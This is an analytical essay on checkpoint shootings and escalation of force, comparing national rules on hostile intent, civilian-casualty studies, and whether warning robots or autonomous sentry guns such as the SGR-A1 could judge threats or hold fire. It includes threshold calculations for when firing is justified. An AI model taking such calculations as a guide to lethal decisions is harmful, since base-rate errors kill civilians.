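Drivers may not hear a shout through closed windows or over the noise of the engine and whatever is going on inside the car. The Italian driver had his window half open to listen for threats, but he was on the phone and his passengers were talking. Even a driver who hears the shout may not know the language. In February 2005, after a car bombing at a Shiite mosque, one US patrol in Iraq had a translator speak through a loudspeaker on an armoured vehicle, according to *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, a log of files that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained under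 freedom-of-information law. This addresses the language problem but requires a translator for every patrol.

Gestures also mean different things in different cultures. A raised fist means "halt" to an American soldier, but a civilian may take it for a greeting, a political salute or a threat. Local drivers may have learned that a flashing light means "go ahead", or that soldiers waving their arms want them to hurry up and clear the road.

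A warning shot can make a frightened driver speed up, because stopping would mean staying where someone is shooting. The Italian driver told an American sergeant after the shooting that he had heard shots from somewhere, panicked and accelerated to get to the airport. His account doesn't fully match the finding that he held a steady speed and then braked, but the reaction is believable for a man who had just collected a kidnap victim and heard gunfire. When the bullets hit, he said into the phone that "they" were attacking, without knowing who they were.

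Other drivers are in a hurry. In January 2005, American troops in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq, killed a couple who were driving home from a hospital at dusk with five of their children. The troops had mistaken them for suicide bombers. The evening curfew was about ten minutes away, so the couple had reason to hurry.

Experience does not always protect people. The Italian driver was an intelligence officer who had driven in Baghdad for years. He believed that the road was open, so he had no reason to interpret a light as a roadblock. The investigators thought that any one of his distractions, including the phone, the wet road and the mood in the car, would have affected his reaction time.

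Most of their unclassified recommendations aimed to give drivers more information sooner. They proposed notices at airports, border posts and car-rental agencies, permanent signs on overpasses, and signs in Arabic and English with international symbols. They also wanted rotating lights and sirens to replace spotlights as the early warning. That makes sense because drivers in most countries already associate lights and sirens with the police or an emergency, but very few have been taught what a soldier's spotlight means.

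In another Iraqi case, soldiers killed a man without any spoken or light warning, and a sweep of the area found no bomb or weapons. According to the ACLU's log, the investigator judged the shooting to be within the rules but advised the Army to order more spotlights for its patrols. This advice is compatible with the earlier recommendation, despite appearing to be its opposite, because a spotlight is a poor warning but still much better than none. The log also notes that nobody took statements from Iraqi witnesses. Without such statements, an army can learn from its soldiers when they gave a warning, but not what it looked like from the road.

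### What a machine changes

A machine's most useful trait here may be that it is expendable. A commander can put one 150 m in front of his soldiers, where he would hesitate to put a person. If the trigger line moves out by the same distance, from 100 m to 250 m, the guard has about 7.4 seconds instead of 0.65 against a car travelling at 80 km/h. The machine doesn't have to be sophisticated or armed. A siren, a lit sign and a camera on a cheap wheeled base would be enough.

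A forward robot can also wait longer than a soldier beside the road, who has to decide before the car reaches him. If the car reaches only a robot, the people behind it can see whether the driver stops, turns round or carries on. A car that carries on at 80 km/h still needs almost 7 seconds to cover the remaining 150 m to them. They still have to judge how much they can infer about a driver's intentions from his failure to stop.

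Machines can repeat a warning in many languages without a translator. The benefit depends on the distance, because a spoken order takes perhaps 2 seconds and a car at 80 km/h covers 44 m in that time. If the line is at 250 m, the machine has time for three orders before it is too late for the driver to stop, but at 100 m it doesn't have time for one. The local language should therefore come first, and lights, sirens and symbols should convey most of the message.

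The Baghdad gunner had to hold a lamp, watch a car, judge its speed, shout and fire a machine gun. A machine could run the lamp, siren and loudspeaker while a radar measured the speed, leaving the soldier to watch the driver. With the radar, it could also easily adjust the trigger line to each car's speed, which soldiers could hardly do themselves. To leave a guard 4 seconds, the line needs to be about 100 m out for a car at 50 km/h and about 175 m out for one at 80 km/h.

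Letting the machine handle only the warnings while a person decides on force brings a further gain. In the original example, with the line at 100 m and the car at 80 km/h, the machine could give its warning as the car crosses the line, 4.5 seconds before it reaches the barrier. For the first 2 seconds, a driver who will stop and one who won't look the same, because neither has touched the brake. That leaves the person at most 2.5 seconds to see the difference, aim and fire. This is better than nothing, but it is too little for an operator who is watching several screens or has a delay on his video link. A commander who wants a human decision has to make the road longer or the cars slower.

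Some problems stay the same or get worse when a robot gives the warnings. A driver who doesn't expect a roadblock will not expect a robot in the road, and he may take it for roadworks. Once he has stopped, somebody still has to go and talk to him. A commander who trusts the machine to give good warnings may start to treat every driver who ignores one as hostile, although glare and fear affect drivers just as much when a machine shines the lamp.

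### A sentry gun that issues a challenge

The best-known machine of this kind is the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun developed in South Korea with Samsung Techwin for the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, an entry in a commercial weapons database, describes heat and motion detectors that alert a command centre. The gun classifies anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and uses voice recognition and an access code to try to identify the person.

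According to Best Practice AI, a directory of AI applications, the system can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use other weapons if no valid code comes back within a short time. An operator can override it and speak to the intruder through a built-in microphone and speakers. So the machine has its own short escalation sequence of a challenge, an alarm, a less-lethal option and deadly fire.

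It is much less clear who chooses between them. In the directory's wording, the system chooses. Human Rights Watch (2012) said the robot can fire if a human gives the command, and called it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, sets out the conflicting evidence. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research said the gun had an autonomous function, as did the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news organisations. Samsung Techwin has publicly denied this, and told *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button.

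Lawfare also cites Myung Ho Yoo, who told an engineering institute in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision about shooting. The article takes this to imply that the robot is able to make that decision. The word "should" is weak evidence for this, since an engineer might say the same about a gun that cannot fire without a person. The other reports are stronger evidence, but they do not show how South Korean troops have set up the guns. The hardware could well have an autonomous mode that nobody switches on, in which case both sides would be partly right.

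The SGR-A1 is a poor model for a checkpoint because it challenges people to give a password. The password separates South Korean soldiers from everyone else, which is reasonable in a place where no one else should be. But a lost driver, a farmer or an Italian intelligence officer at a checkpoint wouldn't know it. The law presumes that an unidentified person there is a civilian, so a sentry would need a challenge that any civilian could pass, such as an order to stop.

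The gun also has far more time than a checkpoint guard. The trade publication SecurityInformed gives its detection range as up to 4 km and its tracking range as up to 2 km, with both halved at night. A person walking towards it would take more than 20 minutes to cover 2 km, which is plenty of time to wake an officer and ask him. Even a car at 80 km/h on an open road would take 90 seconds. On the ramp in Baghdad, however, the gunner first saw the car at about 140 m, and the bend would also have blocked the view of a sensor with a 4 km range.

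## Judging whether a person means harm

If the driver ignores the warnings, someone at the barrier has to decide whether he means to attack. Two studies describe how soldiers have made that judgement. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) draws on about 50 interviews with American service members, veterans, embedded journalists and other experts on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Gaston's *When Looks Could Kill* (2017) compares American, French, German and British practice in Afghanistan, using more than 75 interviews, some of them from the Harvard project. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

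### How soldiers infer intent

Under the American rules, soldiers judge whether an attack is imminent from all the facts and circumstances they know at the time. The rules don't specify which facts matter or how to weigh them. A Marine lawyer told the Harvard clinic, "You know it when you see it." Richard Gross, a military lawyer, said that hostile intent would look different to everybody.

Soldiers start with what the person does. American training material gives the example of a vehicle "purposefully speeding directly at you". This is little help at a checkpoint, because the soldier needs to find out whether the driver is speeding on purpose. An Army lawyer told the clinic that if a car keeps speeding after a warning shot, troops conclude that the driver has noticed the shot, knows their rules and is breaking them deliberately.

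That conclusion holds only if the driver noticed the warning, understood it, was able to obey it, and chose not to. Glare, noise and unfamiliar signals can keep a driver from noticing or understanding a warning. The clinic's interviewees also described a driver with faulty brakes, who could not obey, and one rushing a pregnant woman to hospital, who had a strong reason not to. One officer estimated that nine times out of ten, people who came too close just weren't paying attention.

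What a person's behaviour suggests depends partly on where it happens. In many parts of Iraq, local men with guns were a normal sight, and American troops left them alone because they were guarding their own area. This changed in Sadr City, a district of Baghdad, after an uprising in March 2008. A sergeant said that the threshold for hostile intent there "went way down". A man on a phone in central Kabul is probably calling home, but in a valley where fighters use phones to direct mortar fire, soldiers may suspect him of doing the same.

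A pattern of behavior can be stronger evidence of intent to harm than a single act. A British soldier told Gaston about a man who appeared on a hill with a phone every time the soldier's unit came under fire and disappeared when the firing stopped. The unit got permission to shoot, and a sniper killed him.

Patterns can also suggest that a driver is harmless. In 2006 General Peter Chiarelli, the new commander of the multinational corps in Iraq, told troops to consider how many people were in a car, since suicide bombers usually drive alone. He also standardised procedures and made warning shots a last resort. Civilian deaths and injuries in escalation incidents fell from 480 in the second half of 2005 to 200 in the first half of 2006, though nobody knows how much of the fall came from counting passengers.

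Soldiers learned what was normal among local people. Early in the Iraq war, American troops in some areas routinely shot people who were digging at night, assuming they were planting bombs. The troops later learned that farmers dig at night to avoid the heat. A military lawyer said in 2012 that perhaps a third of people had once considered a man digging by the road at night hostile, but that by then no one did.

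### How soon an attack must be coming

Since 2005, the American standing rules have said that an imminent attack need not be immediate, and they set no limit on how far off it may be. One Army lawyer told the Harvard clinic that the definition, read literally, "almost goes to infinity". NATO's rules, by contrast, define an imminent attack as "manifest, instant and overwhelming".

France, Germany and Britain derive a soldier's right of self-defence from their domestic criminal law, which requires an attack that is under way or about to begin. A German commander gave Gaston the example of a known bomb-maker at work in a remote area, several days by road from any troops. He thought the Americans would consider the man a lawful target but the Germans would not.

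The armies also differ on who can withhold permission to act on hostile intent. For American troops, hostile intent triggers the right of self-defence, which mission-wide restrictions do not remove. Most European forces treat this permission as a separate, offensive authority that governments and commanders can withhold. Germany withheld it until mid-2009 because it did not officially consider itself at war. Britain mostly withheld it after July 2007, partly because too many civilians were dying.

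This difference affects how soldiers may respond to the car at dusk. Many European forces use "hostile act" for conduct short of an attack, such as speeding in a car and ignoring warning signs. An American soldier may treat that car as a matter of self-defence. A European soldier who lacks the extra authority must wait until he believes an attack is about to happen.

Gaston put five situations to soldiers and military lawyers. The table summarises their answers about when they could fire.

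| Situation | United States | France | Germany, from mid-2009 | Britain, mostly after mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man seems about to fire | Could fire first | Most would wait for his shot | Could fire first | Would generally wait for his shot |
| A man has just fired and dropped his weapon | Yes | No, unless he was moving to attack again | About half said yes | No |
| A man is carrying a mortar | Only if he began to set it up or otherwise looked ready to use it | No | Doubtful, since he might be an ally | Only if he was about to use it |
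| A man is digging by the road | Yes, given some reason to suspect a bomb | Only on specific orders and after considering alternatives | In theory, but they were rarely sure enough | No |
| A man is watching troops and talking on a phone | Yes, if other evidence pointed to an imminent attack | Not without special authority | No | No |

These are recollections from a small number of people, and soldiers in the same army sometimes disagreed. The British answers are the most informative, because soldiers who served before the 2007 change said they could fire in most of these situations. That change altered the permission to act on a suspicion, while Britain's law of self-defence stayed the same.

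### The costs of a broad and a narrow reading

Under a broad reading, soldiers may shoot people for ordinary behaviour. In Helmand province, American troops shot a man on sight as he crossed a river with a yellow plastic fuel can, because bomb-makers used such cans. He was unarmed and carried no bomb parts. In another case, four women with sickles had been cutting grass when a platoon commander saw them on a hilltop, took the sickles for weapons, and had the women hit with an anti-tank missile.

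Gaston found the most examples of such mistakes among American troops, and the next most among the British. The broad American definition probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because American soldiers also tended to serve in more violent areas and for longer. Tighter rules did not end the mistakes. In 2013, years after Britain had restricted its troops, British soldiers called in a helicopter strike on a man who was carrying watermelons home from the market, because they thought he was planting a bomb.

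A narrow reading exposes soldiers to attackers who know the rules. Taliban fighters learned that some foreign troops were not allowed to shoot an unarmed man, so they fired and then dropped their weapons. A group of German soldiers watched armed fighters move into firing positions and asked for permission to shoot, but didn't get it because the fighters were not yet an imminent danger to them.

Narrow rules can also tempt people to relabel a threat. In September 2009 a German colonel in Kunduz ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers stuck in mud, saying they posed an imminent threat to his base. The strike killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians who had come to collect fuel. A senior commander told Gaston that, under the restrictions then in force, the colonel could have obtained the strike only by declaring an immediate threat to troops. An operator could get around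 a machine's rules in the same way if the machine accepted such declarations.

Neither study measures how many soldiers died because they held fire, so the studies cannot show where the threshold should be. They suggest that changing the definition reduces errors for one group of people but increases them for another, and that only better information reduces errors for both.

### The Afghan checkpoint shootings

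In March 2010, *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reported that American and NATO troops firing from convoys and checkpoints had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer. According to military statistics, the deaths resulted from 95 shootings. One of the people killed around that time was Mohammed Yonus, an imam who was in a car with his two sons on the way to the religious school where he taught.

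General McChrystal had discussed these shootings with his troops in an online question session, transcribed in Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*. "We've shot an amazing number of people," he said, and to his knowledge none had "proven to have been a real threat to the force". He was speaking of incidents in which someone was hurt during the nine months or so since he had taken command. As far as he knew, none of the vehicles had contained a suicide bomb or weapons, and many had contained families.

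This is strong evidence that the people troops shot in these incidents were very rarely attackers. If all 95 shootings involved harmless people and we treat them as a random sample, the true share of attackers among such targets was probably below about 3%. That figure is rough because some of the 95 shootings may have hurt nobody, and McChrystal's statement did not cover such cases.

The record is much weaker evidence about whether the checkpoints worked. The figures leave out bombers who turned back when they saw the soldiers, or who stayed at home because they expected to be shot. If a bomber blew himself up under fire, staff may have recorded an attack rather than an escalation incident. So the record doesn't show that troops could have stopped shooting without added risk, or that each soldier acted unreasonably given what he knew. McChrystal said he was not criticising the soldiers.

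The longer record suggests that soldiers can make fewer of these mistakes. The Harvard clinic compiled UN figures on how many civilians international and Afghan government forces killed in escalation incidents.

| Year | Civilians killed |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 41 |
| 2009 | 36 |
| 2010 | 45 |
| 2011 | 38 |
| 2012 | 14 |
| 2013 | 31 |

In 2012 the NATO-led force issued new procedures with a clearer definition of hostile intent, and the UN thought that year's drop in deaths reflected greater efforts to tell civilians from real threats. Afghan forces caused most of the deaths in 2013. The figures aren't adjusted for the number of troops or checkpoints, so some of the drop may have other causes.

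### Why most suspicious drivers are harmless

Even a very good judge of drivers would raise mostly false alarms, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 car in 10,000 carries an attacker, and that a detector flags 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

Out of a million cars, 100 carry attackers and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cars. So only 99 of the 10,098 flagged cars, about 1%, carry attackers.

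Now the guard warns every flagged car. Suppose 95% of the attackers ignore the warning, and so do 20% of the harmless drivers. That leaves about 94 attackers and 2,000 harmless drivers. The share of attackers has risen to only about 4.5%, even though every remaining driver looked suspicious and ignored a warning.

The calculation is easier to repeat with odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a driver is an attacker by the ratio of its rate among attackers to its rate among harmless drivers. The detector multiplies the odds by 99. The ignored warning multiplies them by only 4.75 (95% divided by 20%).

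If the two warnings failed for unrelated reasons, a second ignored warning would multiply the odds by 4.75 again and raise the share of attackers to about 18%. But a driver who missed the first shout because he is deaf will miss the second too, and a driver dazzled by a spotlight is still dazzled two seconds later. If 90% of the harmless drivers who missed the first warning also miss the second, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.06, and the share of attackers goes from 4.5% to 4.7%.

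The result also depends heavily on how common attackers are, as the table shows. The other inputs stay the same.

| Cars that carry attackers | After the flag | After one ignored warning | After two, unrelated causes | After two, mostly the same cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 32% | 69% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 4.5% | 18% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

Soldiers are therefore right to let the place affect their judgement. The same behaviour is much stronger grounds for suspicion on a road where bombers strike every week than on one where nobody has seen a bomb in years. But the true rate of attacks is hard to know, and a guard who has just heard about one is likely to overestimate it. Calculating the probability of a threat also doesn't determine how high that probability must be before anyone may use force.

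The calculation suggests choosing a next warning that would still work if the first one failed for an innocent reason. A siren can reach a driver who is dazzled, and a light can reach one who is deaf. A physical obstacle is better still, because a driver who steers carefully around a row of concrete blocks has at least shown that he saw them and can control his car.

### What a machine would need to recognise

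A machine at the barrier would first have to detect objects and identify them correctly. In 2007 an American helicopter crew in Iraq, equipped with good cameras, mistook camera equipment for rifles and a grenade launcher, and killed two Reuters cameramen and ten other civilians. Even a correct identification may reveal little about what a person intends. The soldiers in Helmand correctly identified the fuel can but misjudged what the man meant to do with it.

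The machine would also have to interpret gestures. A driver who reaches under the dashboard may be going for a detonator, his identity papers or the handbrake. Someone who raises both hands may be surrendering or asking what to do.

A machine would also need local knowledge, such as when farmers dig or who normally carries a gun. Engineers could supply some of this. Soldiers took months to learn about night digging, and then their units went home, but an army could send the same lesson to every machine in a day. It could send a wrong lesson just as quickly, and every checkpoint would then make the same mistake.

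Information from other sources may matter more than what a camera shows. American troops were more willing than German troops to fire on suspected lookouts, partly because the Americans could often intercept and translate the suspects' phone calls, which the Germans generally couldn't. A machine linked to intercepts and informants could use this kind of information too. Without those links, it would be like a pilot, who has trouble judging hostile intent "from a thousand feet", as a former UN official told the Harvard clinic.

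Finally, the machine should detect when a case is unlike anything in its training data and pass it to a person. A simple classifier gives every car one of the labels it knows, even if the car is on fire or a cow is standing in front of it. Engineers can add a check for unusual inputs, which would probably flag the cow. It would not flag the driver on his way to hospital, because the sensors can't see inside his car, and from outside it looks like any other speeding car.

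Real attackers are rare, so engineers would have few recordings of them to use as training data. They might instead use past escalation incidents and label a driver as a threat whenever soldiers fired. By McChrystal's account, none of the people hurt in such incidents during roughly his first nine months in command was a known attacker, so a machine trained on those recordings would learn to repeat the soldiers' false alarms. Attackers would also adapt to the machine. For example, they could bring a passenger if it treated lone drivers as suspicious.

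An error rate for such a system means little without the test conditions. If the detector in the example is tested on footage in which half the cars carry attackers, about 99% of its alarms will be correct. At a checkpoint where 1 car in 10,000 carries an attacker, about 1% of the same detector's alarms will be correct.

A buyer also needs to know whether the false alarm rate is per picture or per approach. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces 100 pictures of an approaching car in 4 seconds. If each picture has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during the approach is about 63%. In practice, successive pictures look alike and tend to produce the same errors, so the figure would be lower. But it could still be well above 1%, and a single false alarm is enough to trigger a system that acts on its first alarm.

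### Whether a sensor can detect a threat

In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, a draft paper about a hypothetical police robot, Asaro (2016) argues that the standards for using force rest on human judgements that a machine would struggle to reproduce. An officer has to judge whether a person can cause harm and whether they intend to, and both judgements draw on social expectations about how people behave. A designer would have to build some theory of human gestures into the robot, and Asaro asks whose theory it should be. Police officers and the public often disagree about which movements are threatening.

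His best example is the trial over the beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police officers. Experts went through the video frame by frame to support the police account that King was dangerous. King was lying face down while officers hit him, and the experts treated a movement of his ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. Other people saw a normal reaction to being struck. Everyone had the same footage, so a sharper camera would not have settled the disagreement. An engineer training a machine on that footage would have to choose between the two interpretations.

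Objects can be hard to judge too. Asaro doubted that software would be better than people at telling toy guns from real ones. He made that prediction in 2016, and better software might have since proved it wrong. His point that judging an object depends on context is more durable. A gun in the toy section of a shop is probably a toy, and a rifle carried by a Pashtun shepherd in Afghanistan may not be unusual. Nearly anything can serve as a weapon, so no list of dangerous objects will ever be complete. Some people also can't respond as an officer expects. In one case, police shot a deaf man for not following spoken orders.

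Necessity is even harder to measure than threat, because no sensor can record what would have happened if the guard had waited another second. A machine could estimate it from past cases, but these are poor evidence, because once soldiers have shot a driver, nobody finds out whether he would have stopped.

Asaro's argument doesn't prove that a machine can't judge whether a person means harm. Soldiers also rely only on what they see, hear and already know. Asaro mostly says that these judgements would be difficult to replicate, and he treats whether machines should be allowed to make them as a separate moral question. His argument works best against the idea that a sensor can detect a threat directly, as it detects heat or speed. It is weaker against a machine that combines sensor readings with extensive background knowledge, though such a machine wouldn't necessarily have the right knowledge.

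People also misjudge intent, partly because of fatigue, fear and a desire for revenge, which machines don't have. Soldiers told Gaston that troops new to an area often saw hostile intent in innocent behaviour because they didn't know what was normal. Their judgement improved as they learned, but just before going home they became less willing to take risks and quicker to shoot. Losing a friend made them see threats everywhere, and some wanted revenge. American tours lasted 12 to 18 months, compared with four to six in many other armies, and a French soldier said that even after six months of combat it was hard to "keep a normal perspective".

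Most of Asaro's own examples show human officers getting it wrong, so they support this reply as well as his argument. He anticipates the reply by saying that existing police practice would be far too low a standard for a robot. That seems right when deciding whether to approve a machine, but it is a less convincing reason to keep existing practice if a machine really did make fewer fatal mistakes.

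However, the reply is incomplete because fear explains only some of the errors. Even a calm soldier at the barrier couldn't have known about the faulty brakes or the pregnant passenger, and neither could a machine. The machine's ability to wait longer may help, but a remotely operated robot that can't judge intent could wait just as long.

Human fear can still affect the machine's judgments through its settings, because someone has to choose how suspicious a car must look before the machine raises an alarm. If a bomb killed three soldiers at the next checkpoint that morning, the person choosing will probably be a commander who knew them.

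## Deciding not to use force

Rules of engagement seldom oblige anyone to shoot a driver, however suspicious he looks. The US Army's handbook on escalation of force illustrates this with the example of gunmen who fire on soldiers from a crowded market. The gunmen have committed a hostile act, so the soldiers may shoot back. But with shoppers all around, leaving may be the better choice if the soldiers can get away.

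If the army leaves, the gunmen can attack again tomorrow, and they may tell everyone that they chased it out of the market. So a commander who gives up a lawful shot should have a reason, and the kind of reason affects whether a machine could act on it.

### Four grounds for restraint

One reason not to use force is doubt about the facts. A man with a rifle beside a fruit stall may be an attacker or the stall's owner defending it. Better information could settle this, so doubt is mainly a reason to wait.

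Harm to bystanders can be a reason to hold fire even when soldiers know exactly who is shooting. A commander may think two shoppers' deaths would be too many even where the law would allow an attack.

The wider purpose of the mission may also count against a lawful shot. If the soldiers are in town to win support for the government, a gun battle that closes the market for a month could harm that effort more than letting the gunmen escape, even if every bullet hits a gunman.

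Mercy is a reason to spare someone when none of these other reasons applies. Suppose an informant has identified the driver as a fighter, and the driver stops short of the barrier to change a tyre. Under the conduct-of-hostilities standard, the soldiers may shoot him. One soldier aims at him, sees a tired man struggling with a jack, and decides not to shoot.

A machine could hold fire when in doubt if it could estimate its own uncertainty well. To spare bystanders, it would need to detect them and predict where its bullets would go. It could serve the mission's purpose if someone who understood that purpose gave it suitable instructions. It is much less clear what an engineer would have to build for a machine to show mercy.

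### The 2009 orders in Afghanistan

General McChrystal's 2009 directive limiting air strikes on buildings turned the choice in the market scenario into an order. Days before it came out, military spokesman Rear Admiral Greg Smith explained that troops under fire from a compound should leave if they could do so without undue danger. The troops could still attack insurgents in a house if they were in imminent danger. Smith's reason, according to the Associated Press report in Truthdig's *Order to U.S. Troops*, was that the Taliban often held civilians captive in such compounds.

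Two months later, McChrystal (2009) gave a broader reason in *Afghanistan, Assessment of ISAF Strategy*. ISAF risked "strategic defeat by pursuing tactical wins" that killed civilians or destroyed their property. He wanted commanders to rehearse several responses to an attack, including using force only away from populated areas, de-escalating within them, and breaking contact. Rehearsal matters because soldiers can break contact safely only if they have a way out. A sentry gun fixed to its post can't leave, so its designers have removed one of the best options it would have in the market.

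CNA, an American research organisation that works for the Navy, examined what happened after the force in Afghanistan changed its procedures in 2009 (CNA, 2018). Misidentification had led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused there. Planners therefore began to study normal civilian life in an area before an operation, so that soldiers had fewer judgements to make under pressure. CNA concluded that such measures reduced civilian casualties with "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness".

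This is encouraging but only indirect evidence for holding fire. The measures included better planning and intelligence, which may explain most of the result. A mission can also succeed while the soldiers carrying it out face more danger.

### Civilian deaths and later attacks in Iraq

If restraint serves the mission, killing civilians should make the enemy stronger. *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) tested this with weekly records from all 104 districts of Iraq between February 2004 and February 2009. The data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a group that compiles media, hospital and morgue reports. The data on insurgent violence came from US military records of about 169,000 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces and related targets.

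Condra and Shapiro tested whether a rise in civilian deaths in a district from one week to the next predicted a rise in attacks there the week after. They looked at changes within each district because a simple comparison of districts would be misleading, since places with more fighting have more attacks and more dead civilians. They also controlled for differences between sectarian areas in each half-year, population density and unemployment.

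Interpreting the result as cause and effect depends on the assumption that the number of civilians killed is largely a matter of chance. For example, whether a stray bullet kills someone depends largely on who happens to be in its path. The records are consistent with this assumption. The number of attacks in a district one week was closely correlated with the number the week before (0.95), but the number of civilians killed by the Coalition was hardly correlated with the previous week's number (0.04).

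The table gives the change in weekly attacks per 100,000 residents that one additional civilian death predicted.

| Districts | Death caused by the Coalition | Death caused by insurgents |
|---|---|---|
| All of Iraq | +0.0027 | −0.0167 |
| Mixed | +0.0028 | −0.0176 |
| Sunni | +0.0265 | −0.0323 |
| Shiite | −0.0108 | −0.0061 |
| Kurdish | −0.0694 | −0.0218 |

Only the figures for all of Iraq and for mixed districts are statistically distinguishable from zero. (The article's abstract says that mixed areas did not react against the Coalition, which is apparently a slip, since the text and the results both say that they did.)

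Coalition killings of civilians have a small effect on insurgent attacks. In a district of 500,000 people, about 74 additional deaths would lead to one additional attack the following week. The estimate is about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Killings by insurgents had about six times as large an effect per death, in the opposite direction, with one fewer attack for every 12 civilians killed. Condra and Shapiro's draft of *Who Takes the Blame?* (2010) reports that the effects lasted less than four weeks.

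The main alternative explanation is that Coalition troops expected trouble, became more aggressive and so killed more civilians just before attacks would have risen anyway. One test raised some concern about this, though the result held when the researchers dropped the most unusual district-weeks. They also found that future civilian deaths did not predict present attacks, which is evidence against both following the same trend.

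Civilians may punish whichever side harms them by deciding whom to inform on. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2021) supports this explanation with records of tips to Coalition forces in Iraq. Tips fell after those forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed civilians.

The pattern may not hold in every war. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found that civilian casualties led to more violence in Afghanistan, though not in the short run, and found no similar reaction in Iraq. The two studies can both be right if Iraqis mostly withheld tips for a few weeks while Afghans joined the insurgents over a longer period. Even so, the evidence that restraint has military benefits is modest and varies from place to place. A commander's case for sparing the shoppers is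 much stronger if he also cares about them for their own sake.

### Who carries the risk

Soldiers objected that restraint shifted the danger from civilians onto them. McChrystal partly conceded this in his assessment, arguing that looser protective measures could expose troops and civilians to more risk in the near term but would save lives in the long run.

Shapiro went further and called the choice between protecting civilians and protecting troops a false one. According to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, he estimated that avoiding ten average incidents of civilian casualties in Helmand province meant six fewer attacks on Americans and one fewer American casualty. The estimate doesn't include casualties that soldiers suffer because they held fire. If the estimate is right, holding fire benefits soldiers as a group only when it leads to less than one such casualty for every ten incidents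 it prevents. The soldier who holds fire also bears the risk immediately, while the benefit may go to whoever patrols the district next month.

Since 2025 the US government has moved away from restrictive rules. Hegseth's stated reason resembles the soldiers' objection. When he dismissed such rules at the start of the Iran war, he added that American forces "don't waste time, or lives" (*Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*, The New Republic).

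He also cut the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, against the advice of most of his senior commanders. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* describes an early 2025 poll that gave them three options: a 65% staff cut, a small office in Washington, or abolition. Nine commanders chose the staff cut, the mildest option, and two others rejected all three. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would lead to more misidentified targets. The Army's civilian leadership agreed with abolition.

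By the start of the Iran war, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command had only one of its original 16 staff left. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Early reports blamed outdated intelligence. A larger staff might have caught the error, but nobody has shown that it would have.

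Policy may be shifting again. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed restarting the programme with 70 people, and The Straits Times reports that the targeting doctrine revised that month contains new material on civilian harm. But in September the United States sent no delegation to a NATO-hosted meeting of a group on protecting civilians that it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

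These swings would affect machines differently from soldiers. A sergeant who learned under McChrystal to walk away from a firefight may keep doing so when a new minister mocks the idea, whereas a machine would stop doing so at its next update.

### The argument that a machine can afford to wait

The soldiers' objection suggests a case for machines, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years. It runs roughly as follows.

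1. Soldiers sometimes shoot in doubtful cases because waiting could cost them their lives.
2. A machine has no life to lose.
3. Its designers can therefore make it wait when nobody could fairly ask a soldier to, even until someone has shot at it.
4. Waiting often reveals whether a threat is real.
5. So a machine would kill fewer harmless people without costing its own side more lives.

The first premise is well supported. In McChrystal's assessment, 14% of the civilians killed and 22% of those wounded over six months were casualties of escalation incidents. These incidents tended to involve less experienced and less cohesive units. The soldiers' fear and uncertainty contributed, though fear does not account for every mistake.

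The second and third premises are plausible but show only what designers could do. Mike LeBlanc, president of the robot maker Foundation Future Industries, says in Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* that the highest purpose of his company's robots could be to save someone from kicking in a door that may have a gunman behind it. By his account the soldier clearly benefits, but a family behind the door benefits only if the army has instructed the robot to hold fire while it identifies them.

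A lack of emotion does not guarantee restraint either. In a column on Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, reposted by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva, Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, quotes an Israeli soldier who trusted the system more than a grieving comrade: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The system's lack of emotion apparently removed both a reason for revenge and a reason to hesitate.

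Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the scene. Waiting a few more seconds may show whether the driver brakes, but it may reveal nothing about a man on a hill with a phone.

A person operating a robot from a safe distance could wait just as long as an autonomous robot. Supporters of letting the machine decide alone would also need to argue that the operator is too slow, too biased or likely to lose the connection.

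### How sure is sure enough

A simple calculation shows how much the absence of a human at the barrier could change the decision. Let p be the probability that the car is a threat, C the harm of killing innocent people in it, and T the harm of letting an attack through. If the guard fires, the expected harm is (1 − p)C, because he may have killed innocent people. If he holds fire, it is pT. Firing does less harm only if pT is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives

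p > C/(C + T).

Suppose four people are in the car, two guards are at risk, and every life counts equally. Then C is 4, T is 2, and the guard should fire only if he is more than 67% sure the threat is real. If the car can reach only a robot, which the table values for illustration at a hundredth of a life, T is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%.

| At risk from the car | Driver alone in the car | Four people in the car |
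|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 9% | 29% |
| Two guards | 33% | 67% |
| Only a robot | 99% | 99.8% |

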